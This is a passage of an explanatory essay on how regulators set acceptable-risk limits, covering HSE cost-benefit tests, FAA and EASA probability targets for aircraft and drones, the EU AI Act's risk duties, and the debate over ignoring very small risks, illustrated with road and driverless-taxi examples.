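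Suppose that 1 in 100,000 breakdowns on the two roads is fatal. Taking the slow road then prevents one death per 10 million trips, but adds 60 million minutes of travel, or about 114 years. If the person saved would have lived for another 40 years, and we count a minute of delay as a minute of life lost, which overstates the harm of delay, the sacrifice is nearly three times the benefit. Leaving aside towing fees and time lost to breakdowns, the fast road is better under the break-even rule, but an inspector might well say that a factor of three is not grossly disproportionate.

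If 1 in 10,000 breakdowns is fatal, the delay per life saved is only about 11 years, so the slow road is better even without a bias towards safety. If 1 in a million is fatal, the delay is nearly 30 times the benefit, and the company has a much stronger case for the fast road.

HSE's guidance is to assess the full picture and not a "slice of time", so a company can't avoid the test by considering each trip separately. HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford the precaution, but it does consider whether the precaution is harder to add to existing equipment. So a larger battery might be reasonably practicable in a new model but not in cars already on the road.

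HSE applies similar reasoning to housing. It advises against most significant new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million per year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs much less than making existing ones safer.

A precaution can also create new dangers. Scaffolders sometimes build platforms to catch falling objects, which protects passers-by but puts the scaffolders at risk of falling. According to HSE's guidance, a company should not introduce such a measure if its risks, even when properly controlled, are greater than those it prevents. The slow road would fail this test if crashes during the extra driving killed more people than the breakdowns would have.

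### Aircraft and drones

Aviation regulators set a lower permitted probability for failures with worse consequences. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying large aircraft, deals with failures of on-board systems. It gives these upper limits for the average probability per flight hour, each to the nearest order of magnitude:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
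|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The figure of 1 in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Analysing every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of 1 in a billion.

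For a battery fault that would make an electric aircraft crash, the limit allows a probability of about 1 in 6 billion on a ten-minute flight. No practical number of test flights could confirm a risk that small, and the FAA therefore generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof. With narrow exceptions, it also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, even if the calculated probability is below the limit. This requirement is close to how an exact shield treats a possible outcome, so aviation combines a near-ban with a cap on probability.

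The limits don't cover human error, because the FAA thinks it isn't currently feasible to calculate how likely crews are to make mistakes. They would not have prevented the LaMia crash, in which the commander knowingly took off with too little fuel.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out the current risk assessment for drone flights that need authorization but not full certification. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with other aircraft, the target is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep clear of each other by sight, and one per billion where air traffic services keep them apart. EASA chose these values so that drones would be no more dangerous to uninvolved people than crewed aircraft, a level it considers socially acceptable.

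The method assigns the flight a ground risk class based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It combines this class with the risk of collision to determine how much evidence of safety the operator must provide. The operator doesn't have to calculate the probability of a death. Flying a drone over a large city near an airport requires much more evidence than flying the same drone low over a test range.

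The same target can therefore permit very different risks of exhaustion. Suppose a drone that runs out of energy has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone if it falls on a crowded district and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it falls on farmland. If exhaustion were the only danger, the target would allow the drone to run out of energy once in 10,000 flight hours over the district but once in 10 over the farmland. An owner who had to replace the drone would want a much stricter limit on the farmland flights.

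A target per flight hour doesn't limit total deaths, because it permits more of them as flying increases. *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations* (Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh, 2020) found that the drone rules of the time did not account for how risk builds up when many flights a year pass over the same population. EASA's 2025 target is still per flight hour. In a city of a million people with 10,000 hours of drone flights a day, it would allow between three and four deaths a year. The average resident's risk would then be nearly four times the Dutch limit of 1 in a million per year for populated areas around airports and hazardous sites.

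### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must also be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act gives no numerical limit, so providers have to choose a standard of acceptability and defend it. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 9 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval laws.

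### Ignoring very small risks

A company must still consider risks in even HSE's lowest region, because cheap precautions are still worth taking. Under the de minimis principle, by contrast, a decision-maker may ignore a risk, or treat it as a different kind of risk, once it is small enough. A designer who leaves a very unlikely outcome out of a shield's model relies on something like this principle.

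Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a theory of how people should make decisions should not include a threshold below which risks can be ignored. In their view, such a threshold either tells people to ignore risks they should not ignore, including the certain death of a person, or is impossible for people with limited time and information to use.

Suppose a project is certain to kill exactly one person, chosen at random from 10 million. Each person's risk is 1 in 10 million. If the threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in a million, a decision-maker who considers each person separately will ignore all of these risks, although someone is certain to die.

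The answer can also depend on how the designer divides up the risk. Suppose bad traffic on the fast road comes from 100 possible jams, each in a different place with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and no two ever happen together. If the designer lists the jams separately and ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 1,000, all the jams are left out of the model and the shield allows the fast road. If the designer instead lists "bad traffic" as a single outcome with a probability of 1%, it stays in the model and the shield blocks the road, even though the danger is the same.

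A decision-maker could add up the risks before comparing them with the threshold, but would then have to find and estimate all the small risks that the threshold was meant to let them ignore. It is also unclear which risks to add. A 0.01% risk of exhaustion on one trip is below a threshold of 1 in 1,000, but the risk over 500 such trips is about 4.9%.

Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* They had originally argued that problems arise whether the threshold applies to each risk separately or to all risks together. Requiring good knowledge of a risk before ignoring it would stop a designer from dismissing an unstudied jam, but the risks from 100 well-studied jams could still add up to 1%.

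A more modest defence is that the threshold saves effort. Planners can't consider every risk, though with unlimited time and computing power they would have no reason to ignore any of them. But there is no agreed way to show that a particular threshold saves enough work to justify the harm it lets through.

The designer of a shield can avoid much of the problem by limiting the total first, as the British regulators did for Concorde. For example, the designer might allow all the outcomes left out of the model a combined probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. This doesn't require a precise estimate for each outcome, only a figure that its probability is very unlikely to exceed. Adding these figures is safe even when the outcomes are related, because the chance that at least one happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Dividing one jam into 100 smaller outcomes therefore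 doesn't make the limit easier to meet. The method works only for outcomes that the designer has thought of.

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) defends ignoring small risks, but measures them by how abnormal the bad outcome would be rather than by its probability. An outcome's abnormality is roughly how much it would need a special explanation. A traffic jam is normal, so a designer cannot ignore it, however many separate jams the designer lists. A healthy battery losing all its charge in a second, with no fault anywhere, would be highly abnormal.

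This suits an exact shield, which doesn't use probabilities either. The theory's weakness is that a group of outcomes counts as abnormal if every outcome in it is abnormal, however large the group. In a large enough group, the chance that at least one outcome happens could be substantial. Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised three objections to the theory, one of which extends their earlier argument. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to these objections and suggests ways to modify the theory.

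### Who takes the risk and who saves the time

Someone who drives alone and chooses the fast road saves the six minutes and also bears most of the harm from a breakdown. In a driverless taxi, the passenger saves six minutes and may be stranded, while the company gains because its cars complete more trips. A stranded taxi also delays the drivers stuck behind it, who gain nothing from its taking the fast road.

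Jiang and colleagues use "third party" for people who have no part in a drone flight and don't directly benefit from it. EASA's targets protect these people. People who take part in the operation should instead give informed consent to the risk. By that standard, a taxi company should tell its passengers about the 1% risk and offer them the slow road. HSE similarly sets a limit for the public that is ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

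Compensation can make an unequal arrangement fairer, though not for a passenger who dies. Those who save time on the fast road could compensate a stranded passenger for up to ten hours and still gain overall. Without compensation, the break-even rule shows only that the winners gain more than the loser loses.

A low average risk can also hide a high risk to particular people. Between 1994 and 1999, gas use killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, which is below HSE's broadly acceptable level. But some landlords saved money by skipping simple safety checks, and their tenants, often young people, bore the risk. HSE took enforcement action despite the low average.

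Drone routes can create the same problem. Suppose 10,000 deliveries a year pass over one house, and each has a 1 in a billion chance of killing someone who is always at home there. That person's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, ten times the Dutch limit. Spreading the flights evenly over ten routes would bring the risk at each house down to the limit, but some of those routes would be longer, so deliveries on them would take more time and battery power.
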